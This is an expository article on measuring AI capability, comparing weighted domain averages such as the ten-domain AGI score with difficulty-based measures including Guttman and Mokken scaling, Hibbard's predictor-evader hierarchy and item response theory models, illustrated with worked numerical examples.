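# Difficulty-weighted ability measures and item response theory for AI systems

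## Adding up domain scores, and the alternative of ordering tasks by difficulty

Difficulty-weighted ability measures score an AI system by how hard tasks can get before it stops solving them. They are an alternative to the more familiar method of averaging results across several subject areas. Much of the mathematics behind the difficulty-based measures comes from item response theory, the statistics of modern human testing. The rest comes from attempts to define difficulty for any person, animal or program that can take a test.

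The agent is whatever takes the test, whether an AI system, a person, an animal or a group. An item is one problem in the test, which testers usually mark as solved or not solved. AI systems often solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next, so Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, defines performance as the average result expected over repeated attempts. For an item marked as solved or not solved, this is the success rate. A domain is a group of items that testers treat as one subject, such as mathematics or coding. A domain weight is the share of the total score that the domain determines.

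Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter formalized a common understanding of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains. A measure of intelligence in this sense has to combine results from different domains, and those results can vary widely. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra that include 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. The plain average of the two is about 78%, but it rises to 88% if mathematics counts three times as much and falls to 68% if the command-line tasks do. We can't use an agreed test of general intelligence to decide which weighting is right because, as the AGI Society also points out, there isn't one.

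### How a choice of domains picks the winner

Changing the weights can also change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose two agents take a test with three domains, one of which is language, and the testers then split language into reading and writing. Each agent does as well in reading as in writing, so both new domains repeat its old language score.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Language | Average, three domains | Average, language split in two |
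|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.567 | 0.575 |

A wins before the split and B wins after it, though neither agent has got better or worse at anything. The split raised the weight of language from a third to a half and cut mathematics from a third to a quarter. In general, A beats B by 0.4 in mathematics and loses by 0.1 in coding and 0.2 in language, so A leads exactly when

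0.4 × (weight of mathematics) > 0.1 × (weight of coding) + 0.2 × (weight of language).

Someone who preferred A could instead split mathematics into algebra and geometry, and A would lead by 0.675 to 0.550. Averaging over all the items doesn't help either, because each subject's weight then depends on how many items people happened to write for it.

People who rank countries faced this problem long before people who rank AI systems. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices of things like technological achievement, warns that "equal weighting does not mean 'no weights'". It says that weights are value judgements whichever method produces them, and that weighting variables equally gives more weight to dimensions that contain more of them.

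An obvious fix is to count duplicate subjects only once, but it can be hard to tell which subjects are duplicates. The OECD gives the example of an index of readiness for electronic business, in which the share of firms using the internet and the share of firms with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. The two shares might measure the same thing, or they might measure two stages in adopting a technology that each deserve full weight. The correlation can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the index is for. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) addresses the same problem for AI benchmarks and looks for weights that stay stable when someone adds a copy, or a near copy, of an existing task. This works well for exact copies. Near copies require a measure of distance between tasks, so some of the judgment that went into choosing the weights now goes into choosing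 the distance.

Another option is to ignore the sizes of the scores and let each domain vote. In the example, B would win by two domains to one, and A's large lead in mathematics, which gave it the highest average, would count as only one win. This has some appeal because a few outlying tasks can dominate a mean, as *Beyond Arrow* (2026) notes. But a vote, like an average, depends on how the domains are divided. If mathematics were split in two, the vote would be tied. A more fundamental problem is that no voting rule can have every property one would want for every possible pattern of preferences, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. *Beyond Arrow* argues that a sensible combined ranking is still possible if the rankings from different benchmarks share enough structure. Benchmark results do often vary along only a few dimensions, sometimes close to one.

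### Ten domains at 10% each

The best-known recent score made by adding up domain scores comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. They score ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI. They briefly justify the equal weights as a way "to prioritize breadth" and cover the major areas of cognition.

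| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

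Both models are old by now, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for no others.

The score works as a measure of breadth. A system that is superb at mathematics and nothing else gets 10%, which seems about right. With any positive weights, a total of 100% requires full marks in every domain, so the definition of AGI doesn't depend on the weights. But the weights do affect how far a weaker system appears to be from AGI. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. (Khoja is a co-author of the definition.) GPT-5 has full marks in two domains and zero in a third, so different weights could give it any total between 0% and 100%. Nobody would defend the extreme weightings, but many in between are defensible.

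The division into ten domains is also a choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that one standard list of the theory's broad abilities, by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, has a single entry for long-term storage and retrieval. The AGI score counts these as two domains. Merging them and weighting the resulting nine domains equally raises GPT-5 from 57% to 61%, but GPT-4 only from 27% to 28%. This is a real example of the effect of splitting reading and writing, though here it is too small to change which model leads.

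Like the AGI score, Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on research on human cognition to list ten parts of general intelligence. Memory makes up three of the ten parts in the AGI score but only one in DeepMind's list, which has separate entries for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), and none for mathematics. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting what percentage of a sample of adults the system outperforms on each part, rather than adding up the ten results.

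The AGI score weights skills unequally within domains. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4% of the total and planning 1%. In reading and writing, recognising letters and words is worth 1%, and the other three skills are worth 3% each. So even a scheme with one simple rule at the top involves dozens of smaller decisions about what matters.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects to the equal weights, using the example of a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage. In the total, the nine points it earns for speed offset most of the ten it loses for being unable to retain anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues make much the same point about their own score. They write that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside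 the total. They also grant that other weightings could be reasonable.

The amnesia case is really a complaint about adding, and new weights alone won't answer it. In any weighted sum a surplus in one domain can pay for a deficit in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten domains and the equal weights and changes the rule for combining them. The generalised mean of n scores s₁, …, sₙ is

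M(p) = ( (s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p).

At p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The limit as p approaches 0 is the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores), and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. For GPT-5, the ordinary average is 58%, the figure in the first version of the AGI paper, while the geometric mean is 16% and the harmonic mean is about zero. Fourati proposes averaging M(p) over all p from −1 to 1, which gives 24%.

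Fourati's 16% depends on how the zero among GPT-5's scores is handled. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with a millionth. Replacing it with a hundredth, which seems no less natural, gives about 39%. Still, the general worry remains that two people can agree on the domains, the weights and every domain score, yet disagree about whether GPT-5 is over halfway to AGI or has hardly started.

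### How far up does the agent get?

Ordering tasks by difficulty addresses a different problem with averages. Burden imagines testing a system on mazes. An 80% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the mazes were like, because they may all have been trivial. Burden would rather report something like the size of the largest maze the system can reliably solve.

Suppose a system solves every maze up to ten squares across and none that are bigger. It scores 80% on a test with eighty small mazes and twenty large ones, and 20% if those numbers are reversed. Both tests give the same limit of ten squares. Burden sees this as the main advantage of measuring capabilities rather than test performance, since the result shouldn't change with the mix of easy and hard items. But the evaluator has to know what makes an item hard, and the agent's successes and failures have to follow that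 order of difficulty. Burden gives the example of a chess program that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur, which has no clear place on a scale of difficulty.

People use "weighting by difficulty" for three different procedures, which can lead to different conclusions from the same results. Suppose a test has five levels of difficulty, with the same number of items at each. Agent C solves 100%, 90%, 70%, 40% and 10% of the items as the levels get harder, while Agent D solves 60% at every level. C's plain average is slightly higher, at 62% to D's 60%.

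One procedure gives hard tasks more points. If an item at level 1 earns one point and an item at level 5 earns five, D gets 60% of the available points and C gets 47%. This is still a sum, weighted by level, and the choice of five points rather than two or fifty is as open to argument as any domain weight.

Another method looks for the hardest level that the agent passes. It needs a reliability threshold, the success rate that counts as passing. This method doesn't trade points off against each other, but the choice of threshold can change which agent ranks higher. At a threshold of 50%, D ranks higher because it passes level 5 and C passes only level 3. At 80%, C ranks higher because it passes level 2 and D passes no level.

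Item response theory instead treats ability as a hidden quantity on the same scale as difficulty, and estimates the value that best explains the whole pattern of successes and failures. C's results fit such a model because they fall steadily as the items get harder. D's results fit it badly, which is a reason to question whether these "levels" track anything that makes items hard for D.

That last doubt is a reason to ask where the difficulty numbers come from. There are four main sources:

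- Other agents' results: an item is hard if few agents in some comparison group solve it, which makes the difficulty population-based.
- Human time: an item is hard if a person with the right skills needs hours for it and not minutes.
- Rated demands: human or AI judges grade each item on how much it asks of the agent, for instance in reasoning or background knowledge.
- Solution complexity: an item is hard if even the simplest procedure that solves it is long or takes many steps to run, which makes the difficulty intrinsic, since nobody has to look at any agent's results to compute it.

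They need not agree. A long multiplication takes a person a while and a computer no time worth mentioning.

Ordering tasks by difficulty is attractive because it seems to avoid the dispute over whether memory should count as one domain or three. The maze-solver's score of ten squares contains no domain weights. But mazes are one kind of task, and a test of general ability has to place a proof, a translation and a software bug on the same scale. Does ordering tasks by difficulty remove the need to choose domain weights, or does building the scale require the same choice?

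## Ability as the hardest level an agent reliably passes

The simplest difficulty-based score is the hardest level an agent passes. Write p(h) for the agent's success rate at level h, counting up from the easiest level, and τ for the reliability threshold. "The hardest level it passes" can then mean two things:

- Highest pass: the largest h with p(h) ≥ τ.
- Unbroken run: the largest h such that p(j) ≥ τ at every level j from 1 to h.

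These agree if the success rate drops below the threshold once and stays there. Otherwise they can differ a lot. Take a threshold of 80% and an agent with these results:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98% | 95% | 40% | 92% | 90% | 88% | 86% | 84% | 82% | 30% |

The agent's highest pass is level 9, but its unbroken run ends at level 2. The unbroken run matters to someone who plans to give the agent every job up to some level, because failures on easy jobs still cost money. The highest pass matters to someone worried about the most dangerous thing the agent could do. The seven-level gap may also mean that level 3 has many items that are easy for people but hard for this agent.

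### When passing a hard item implies passing the easy ones

The sociologist Louis Guttman described the ideal case in 1944. On a Guttman scale, anyone who passes an item also passes every easier item. For example, a pupil who can do long division can also multiply, and one who can multiply can also add. Ten items allow 1,024 patterns of passes and failures, but only 11 fit a Guttman scale, one for each possible number of passes, so you can work out which items an agent passed from how many it passed.

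If the items formed a Guttman scale, much of the argument about weights would be irrelevant. On such a scale, an agent that solves more items than another solves everything the other solves and more, so it scores higher under any positive weights. The weights would affect only the size of its lead.

Real data rarely fit perfectly. A Guttman error is a case where an agent passes a harder item and fails an easier one. The agent in the table commits six at the level of whole levels, since it fails level 3 and passes levels 4 to 9. The usual summary of such errors is Loevinger's coefficient H, which *A latent trait approach to measuring HIV/AIDS related stigma in healthcare professionals* gives in this form:

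H = 1 − (observed Guttman errors) / (errors expected by chance).

Suppose 80 of 100 agents solve an easy item and 30 solve a hard one. If the two results were unrelated, about six agents (20% of the 30) would solve the hard item but fail the easy one. If only three do, H is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. *Mokken scale analysis of mental health and well-being questionnaire item responses* (Stochl, Jones and Croudace, 2012) reports that researchers usually regard a set of items with H below 0.3 as not forming a scale, and one with H above 0.5 as forming a strong scale.

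The Mokken scale, which the political scientist Rob Mokken introduced in 1971, is the probabilistic version of Guttman's idea. The weaker of its two models assumes that the results depend on one hidden trait, that the chance of solving each item never falls as the trait rises, and that, for an agent with a given level of the trait, solving one item doesn't affect the chance of solving another. These assumptions are enough to rank agents by the number of items they solve. The stronger model also assumes that the items have the same order of difficulty for every agent, so an agent that solves six items out of ten is most likely to have solved the six easiest.

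Threshold measures require the stronger model to hold, at least approximately. Without a shared order of difficulty, "level 3" may be harder than "level 9" for some agents, as it was for the agent in the table. The stronger model can fail even when the weaker one holds. Stochl and colleagues found that all 14 items of a well-being questionnaire met the weaker model's conditions, but four violated the stronger model's.

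*Zipbench* (2026), which describes a method for shrinking benchmarks, provides some evidence that AI systems produce this pattern. Its experiments ran 20 language models repeatedly on each of four benchmarks. Success rates were high on easy items, dropped near a point that differed between models, and stayed low on hard items. *Zipbench* argues that if a benchmark mixed two quite different skills, one would expect some models with equal scores to solve entirely different items.

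Ruling out that extreme case still leaves room for milder ones. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) examines 1,348 language models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, yet one is better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other is better at a type of logic puzzle. In another pair, which model does better depends on whether the correct answer is option A or option C. So a model's overall success rate can fall steadily as difficulty rises, while which items it solves also depends on the kind of task, or even on which option is correct.

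The order of difficulty is even less reliable if it comes from people. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models that grade short written answers, finds no reliable relationship between the items on which human graders disagree and the items on which models do badly. This evidence is indirect, because disagreement is only one kind of difficulty, and the estimate is imprecise. But it suggests that it would not be strange for an agent to fail level 3 and pass level 9 when people have ordered the levels.

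### Hibbard's hierarchy of opponents

The measure that Bill Hibbard (2011) proposed in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* doesn't allow gaps between levels. Hibbard was responding to Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, which adds up an agent's rewards across all computable environments and gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. Hibbard thought this weighting was backwards, since longer programs usually make harder environments. For any positive ε, all but a finite number of environments together contribute less than ε to the score. Legg and Hutter's measure also counts rewards from the first step, which leaves the agent no time to learn.

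Hibbard's alternative has the agent play a game against other programs:

1. In each round the agent, called the predictor, and its opponent, called the evader, each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice.
2. Both choices then become visible. The predictor wins the round if they match, and the evader wins if they differ.
3. The game goes on forever. The predictor learns to predict the evader if, after some round, it wins every round.

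The levels depend on how much computing the evaders do. Let tₑ(n) be the largest number of steps that evader e needs to choose its next digit after n rounds, over all the predictions it might have seen. (The phrase "over all the predictions" comes from Alexander and Hibbard (2021), who fix a small error in the original definition in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*.) Hibbard then takes a list g₁, g₂, … of the primitive recursive functions. Roughly, these are the functions that a program can compute if it always fixes the number of times a loop will run before starting the loop. The time limit for level m is

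fₘ(n) = the largest value of gᵢ(j) for i ≤ m and j ≤ n.

Level m contains every evader whose running time tₑ(n) stays below fₘ(n) from some round onwards. The agent's score is the highest level m at which it learns to predict every evader. It scores 0 if there is no such level, and infinity if it succeeds at every level.

Hibbard suggests starting the list with slow-growing functions, for example the constants 1 to 100 followed by n, 2n, 3n, up to 100n. Level 150 then contains the evaders that eventually need fewer than 50n steps. Since the time limit never falls as the level m rises, each level includes all the evaders from the levels below it. An agent that passes level 9 therefore also passes level 3, and the highest level an agent passes equals the number of consecutive levels it passes starting from level 1.

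For any given level, some agent can reach it. After n rounds, this agent simulates the first n programs on a fixed list of all programs and copies the first one that fits the evader's behaviour so far. Each wrong program can cause at most one wrong prediction, and only finitely many programs come before the right one. But an evader with enough computing time can simulate the agent and choose the opposite digit, so any agent whose running time has a primitive recursive limit has a finite score.

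### Why nobody can compute the score

Alexander and Hibbard prove that no program can compute this score for every agent. Their proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

A predictor that always outputs 1 loses every round to an evader that always outputs 0, so its score is finite. Because every level is attainable, some predictor P has a higher score. For any program M, we can build a third predictor that runs M for n steps in round n, then outputs 1 if M hasn't stopped and whatever P would output if it has.

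If M never stops, the new predictor predicts 1 forever and gets the low score. If M does stop, the new predictor behaves like P from some round onwards and scores higher. A program that could decide whether the new predictor outscores the one that always predicts 1 could therefore also decide whether M stops. So no program can even decide, in general, which of two agents has the higher score.

Hibbard also gives a version for machines with a fixed number of internal states, where level m contains all evaders with at most m states. The score becomes a pair (m, t), in which t is the round by which the agent has learned to predict all of them, so faster learners do better. The halting argument doesn't apply here. Two finite machines that play each other must eventually repeat themselves, so one can check each match in finite time. But there are many matches to check, since an evader with five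 states can have any of ten billion rule tables.

### Different ways to measure growth

Alexander and Hibbard separate two ideas in the original measure. The first is that an agent is more intelligent if it can predict evaders whose running times grow faster. The second is to turn growth rates into numbers by using a function's position on a list. They argue that the second is a free choice, and that any other method of measuring growth would give its own intelligence measure.

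The choice of functions matters. On Hibbard's sample list, going from 150 to 151 means going from 50n steps to 51n, which is hardly an improvement, but another list could have a far faster-growing function at 151. The measure also gives all sufficiently strong agents the same score, infinity.

Computer scientists usually compare growth rates with Big-O notation, which ignores constant factors. A running time is O(n²) if it eventually stays below some constant times n². One could likewise classify an agent as O(n²) if it learns to predict every evader with such a running time. This classification makes very fine distinctions, but it gives a set of classes rather than a number, and some agents can't be compared. For example, some evaders might do a huge amount of computing in even rounds and very little in odd ones, while others do the reverse. If one agent learns to predict all of the first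 kind but fails against some of the second, and another agent does the opposite, neither ranks above the other.

Alexander and Hibbard show that no formula can assign every growth rate a real number if faster growth must always get a higher number and the numbers have no upper limit. If some functions score above 1, others above 2, others above 3 and so on, there is a function that outgrows all of them. Its score would have to exceed every whole number, and no real number does. Their other options use different kinds of numbers, such as the ordinals, which continue past all the whole numbers. These options have drawbacks too. A slow-growing hierarchy indexed by ordinals distinguishes weak agents more finely, while a fast-growing one reaches stronger agents before it runs out.

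### Every task, or most tasks?

Hibbard's agent has to beat every evader at a level. This rule needs no weights within the level, and adding a second copy of an item doesn't change the result, whereas it would shift an average. But one narrow failure can keep the score low. An agent that could prove any theorem but couldn't tell left from right in a picture couldn't pass the level of the easiest left-right item. The choice of test items also matters a lot, because a new kind of item can lower a score but never raise it. Occasional random slips can also lower a score a lot. An agent with a 99.9% chance of solving each of 1,000 items has only a 37% chance of solving them all.

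The natural alternative is to require an agent to solve most of the tasks at a level, but then the result depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent solves 90% of the logic puzzles at some level and 60% of the grammar questions. With a threshold of 80%, it passes if at least two thirds of the tasks are logic puzzles, and fails otherwise. These proportions are domain weights, so the measure still depends on them.

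One compromise is to require 80% in each domain separately. The tester then doesn't have to decide how much each domain counts, but still has to decide what the domains are. That choice matters if splitting a domain exposes a weak spot, though not if the two halves are equally easy.

Hibbard mentions a different relaxation, in which the agent passes against an evader if it correctly predicts some required proportion of rounds between 0.5 and 1. This allows for mistakes within a task, but not for tasks the agent can't do. The lower limit is 0.5 because random guessing already wins half the rounds.

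### Choosing a threshold, and the effect of luck

There is no natural threshold for reliability. A 50% success rate may be good enough if someone can easily check answers and try again. It's much less useful for a job with many steps that must all succeed. If a job has ten independent steps, an agent that is 80% reliable at each step has an 11% chance of finishing it, while one that is 99% reliable has a 90% chance. Researchers who measure difficulty in human working time often report results at both 50% and 80% for reasons like this.

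High thresholds are also hard to test. With 20 items at a level, a 99% threshold requires a perfect score. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would pass 36% of the time, while an agent with a true rate of 99% would fail 18% of the time.

Taking the maximum also tends to select lucky results. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 60% at each of seven levels, and the threshold is 80%. It should pass none of them. But with ten items per level, it has a 17% chance of getting at least eight right at any one level, and a 72% chance of doing so on at least one of the seven. The highest level it passes will therefore usually overstate its ability, and adding more levels makes this worse.

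Requiring an unbroken run of passes has the opposite bias and tends to understate ability. An agent with a true success rate of 90% at each of eight levels should pass them all, but with ten items per level it has a 44% chance of failing at least one. More items help a great deal. With 100 per level, the chance of a false pass in the first example falls from 72% to below one in a thousand. Testers who can't use that many items can instead estimate ability from the results at all levels together, so that no single lucky or unlucky level decides the score.

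## Item response theory: estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory estimates an agent's ability from its results on all the items at once, and can estimate the difficulty of the items from the same results. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published its simplest model in 1960. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick published a general framework in 1968, and Allan Birnbaum added two more flexible models the same year. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) report in *Item Response Theory* that most large national and international school assessments, including PISA, now rely on the theory.

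Each model is a formula for the chance that a particular agent solves a particular item. The formula includes the agent's ability and the item's difficulty, neither of which is directly observable.

### The Rasch model

Write θ for an agent's ability, b for an item's difficulty and P for the agent's chance of solving the item. In the Rasch model,

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ, called the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters:

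| Ability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving the item | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which an agent has a 50% chance of solving it, so abilities and difficulties share one scale. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success, P/(1 − P), by about 2.72 on every item.

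The item characteristic curve shows the chance of solving one item as a function of an agent's ability. In the Rasch model it is S-shaped. It starts near 0% for very weak agents, climbs most steeply at θ = b, where it passes 50%, and levels off near 100% for very strong ones. A harder item has the same curve, shifted to the right. Since all the curves have the same shape, they never cross, and the items have the same order of difficulty for every agent. The stronger Mokken model also requires this shared order.

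### Adding slopes and guessing

Real items differ in how sharply they separate weak agents from strong ones. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

A large a makes the curve steep, so a small difference in ability near b greatly changes the chance of success. An item with a small a has a flat curve, perhaps because its wording is ambiguous or because success depends on something other than θ. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks, uses a curve of this form with whole benchmarks in place of items.

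When items have different slopes, their curves can cross. Suppose one item has a = 2 and b = 0, and another has a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. An agent with an ability of −2 has a 2% chance on the steep item and a 22% chance on the flat one. For an agent with an ability of 2, the chances are 98% and 68%. The steep item is therefore harder for the weak agent and easier for the strong one, even though each item has a single difficulty value. According to Stemler and Naples in *Rasch Measurement v. Item Response Theory*, letting the curves cross brings more information into the ability estimate, but the scale may no longer mean the same thing for everyone who takes the test. Followers of Rasch would often rather rewrite or drop an item that doesn't fit than give it its own slope.

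Multiple-choice items have another complication, since an agent with no idea of the answer will sometimes pick it anyway. The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter c:

P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b)).

The curve now levels off at c on the left instead of at zero. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, draw an example with a = 2, b = 3 and c = 0.1. The chance of success is 10% for very weak agents, 21% at an ability of 2, 55% at an ability of 3 and 89% at an ability of 4. With guessing, b is the ability at which the chance of success is halfway between c and 100%, rather than 50%. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo see no need for c when they apply the models to AI systems that play video games, because an agent that presses buttons at random scores badly.

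### What the models assume

Like the weaker Mokken model, all three models assume that there is a single ability and that results are independent given that ability. They also assume that the chance of success rises with ability, whereas the Mokken model requires only that it never falls.

AI systems often fit the assumption of a single ability poorly. For example, the two language models with almost the same total on BIG-Bench Hard had different strengths. Statisticians have built statistical models with several abilities for such cases, but ranking systems in one list requires a single number for each.

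Independence fails if, say, five questions are about the same passage. An agent that misreads the passage may get all five wrong, and the model will count one mistake as five separate pieces of evidence. Chen and colleagues explain that independence is closely related to the assumption of a single ability, because a second ability that the model leaves out will show up as unexplained links between items.

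Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that current AI systems break these assumptions systematically. It may be reasonable to treat people's slips as random noise, but a language model's mistakes often depend on how a question was phrased or formatted, what came earlier in the conversation, and settings such as how random its answers are. The same few people usually write all of a benchmark's questions, usually with only one wording for each. If a model handles the writers' style badly, its errors share a cause, and adding more questions in the same style won't average them out. Jo and Wilson suggest testing several wordings of each question, though they admit that nobody knows the true range of natural wordings. I think an ability estimate from a single style of question is best read as ability at questions in that style.

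Checking whether success rises with ability is easier. If strong agents do worse than weak ones on an item, its estimated discrimination is negative. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo expect no such items in a well-chosen test. A common cause of negative discrimination is a wrong answer key, because agents that work out the right answer then lose the point.

Chen and colleagues note that, with enough data, item response models usually fail a strict statistical test of fit. In practice, the misfit matters only if it is large enough to change the conclusions.

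### Fitting abilities and difficulties at the same time

Let x be 1 if an agent solved an item and 0 if it didn't. By the independence assumption, the probability of a whole table of results is the product, over all agents and items, of P for each success and 1 − P for each failure. This product is called the likelihood. If the difficulties and discriminations are already known, estimating an agent's ability just means finding the θ with the highest likelihood, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the two-parameter model in this way for AI agents. Usually, though, neither the abilities nor the item parameters are known. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe Birnbaum's way around this:

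1. Start with rough abilities, such as the number of items each agent solved.
2. Treat those abilities as correct and find the item parameters that fit best.
3. Treat those item parameters as correct and find the abilities that fit best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

Maximising the likelihood over all abilities and difficulties at once doesn't necessarily lead to the right difficulties as more agents are added. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) traces this to the number of unknowns, because every new agent adds another ability to estimate.

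On a test with two items, the joint method estimates the gap between their difficulties as twice its true size, even with a million agents. Suppose the Rasch model is true and the difficulties differ by 1. Agents that solve both items or neither don't help estimate the gap, because an infinitely high or low ability fits their results perfectly. Among agents that solve exactly one item, a share σ(1), or 73%, solve the easier one. The joint method places each of these agents halfway between the two estimated difficulties. If those difficulties differ by d, the method predicts a share of σ(d/2), which matches the observed share only when d = 2.

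The two standard remedies are the marginal and conditional methods. The marginal method assumes that abilities come from some distribution, typically a bell curve, and averages over it instead of estimating each ability separately. The conditional method compares only agents that solved the same number of items, which removes the abilities from the equations, but it works only for the Rasch family. Chen and colleagues report that the marginal method is now the most common. They add that the joint method becomes accurate as the numbers of agents and items both grow, so the joint method's flaw matters much less for a benchmark with thousands of items.

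All these methods give population-based difficulties. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo stress that a different set of agents or items may change every estimate.

### Where the zero and the unit come from

If you add 10 to every ability and every difficulty, θ − b stays the same, and so does every predicted probability. In the two-parameter model, you can also double all the abilities and difficulties and halve all the discriminations without changing a(θ − b). These versions fit any data equally well, so researchers have to fix the zero and the unit by convention. According to Chen and colleagues, the usual choice is to give the abilities a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The Rasch model fixes the unit by setting every discrimination to 1, so researchers only have to choose the zero, for example by setting the average difficulty to 0.

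Under the usual convention, an ability of 0 therefore means average ability for the group that the testers used, not a complete lack of ability. An agent at 2 is not twice as able as an agent at 1, since moving the zero would change the ratio. The steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 multiply the odds of success by the same factor, but it is harder to say whether they are equal in any other sense.

### In the Rasch model, only the number of successes counts

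One might expect a method built around difficulty to give more credit for hard items. The Rasch model doesn't, at least when every agent takes the same items. The probability that an agent produces a particular pattern of results is

e^(rθ − Σbx) / Π(1 + e^(θ − b)),

where r is the number of items it solves, Σbx is the sum of their difficulties, and the product in the denominator runs over all the items. The pattern affects how θ enters this formula only through r. Two agents with the same r must therefore get the same estimate, which is the value of θ at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number:

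ΣP = r.

Suppose five items have difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. One agent solves the three easiest and another solves the three hardest. Both get an ability estimate of about 0.59, because at that ability the chances of success are 93%, 83%, 64%, 40% and 20%, which add up to 3, the number of items each agent solved.

Solving the hardest items is evidence of high ability, and failing the easiest ones is evidence of low ability. In this model the two cancel exactly. For instance, solving the item at difficulty 2 and failing the item at −2 is about 55 times less likely than the reverse, whether the agent is weak or strong. The pattern is therefore surprising, but it doesn't help us tell weak agents from strong ones. The conditional method works for the same reason. Once we know how many items an agent solved, knowing its ability doesn't help us predict which ones.

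If every agent takes every item, the Rasch model ranks agents in the same order as a count of correct answers and changes only the spacing between them. Solving three of the five items gives an ability estimate of 0.59, and solving four gives 1.93. Solving all five gives an infinite estimate, because a higher ability always makes a perfect record more probable. Assuming in advance how abilities are distributed can avoid infinite estimates, but the score of an agent with a perfect record then depends heavily on that assumption.

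An ability estimate from five items is also very imprecise. Its standard error in the Rasch model is roughly 1/√ΣP(1 − P), which is 1.1 in this example. An item adds most to the sum when P is 50%, so items that are far too easy or far too hard for an agent barely improve the estimate.

### In the two-parameter model, discrimination sets the weight

To find the best θ in the two-parameter model, take the logarithm of the likelihood for one agent:

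log L = Σ [x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P)].

The slope of P with respect to θ is aP(1 − P). Differentiating therefore gives a(1 − P) for each success and −aP for each failure, or a(x − P) in both cases. At the maximum these terms add up to zero:

Σa(x − P) = 0, or equivalently Σax = ΣaP.

The left side of the second equation is the total discrimination of the items the agent solved. The right side rises with θ and is the same function for every agent that takes the test. So an agent whose solved items have a higher total discrimination gets a higher ability estimate. Difficulty affects only the right side, where it shifts the scale for every agent without changing their ranking.

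If the five items have discriminations of 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, from easiest to hardest, an agent that solves only the two easiest has an ability of −0.52, because the discriminations of its solved items add up to 3. An agent that solves only the three hardest has a total of 2 and an ability of −1.39. The second agent gets the lower ability estimate even though it solved more items, and harder ones. The Rasch model would rank the second agent higher, at 0.59 compared with −0.59 for the first.

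Lacourly, San Martín and colleagues (2018), in *IRT scoring and the principle of consistent order*, looked for such cases in one form of Chile's 2016 university admission test in mathematics, which had 75 items and 63,498 test-takers. To compare two students, they listed the items each had solved from hardest to easiest. If one student's list was at least as long as the other's, and its items were at least as hard at every position, that student should not score lower. Under the two-parameter model, 97.7% of the students outscored at least one person they should not have by this rule. One student outscored 21,054 such people, about a third of all test-takers. Some of the people outscored in this way had solved 12 more items than the student who scored above them.

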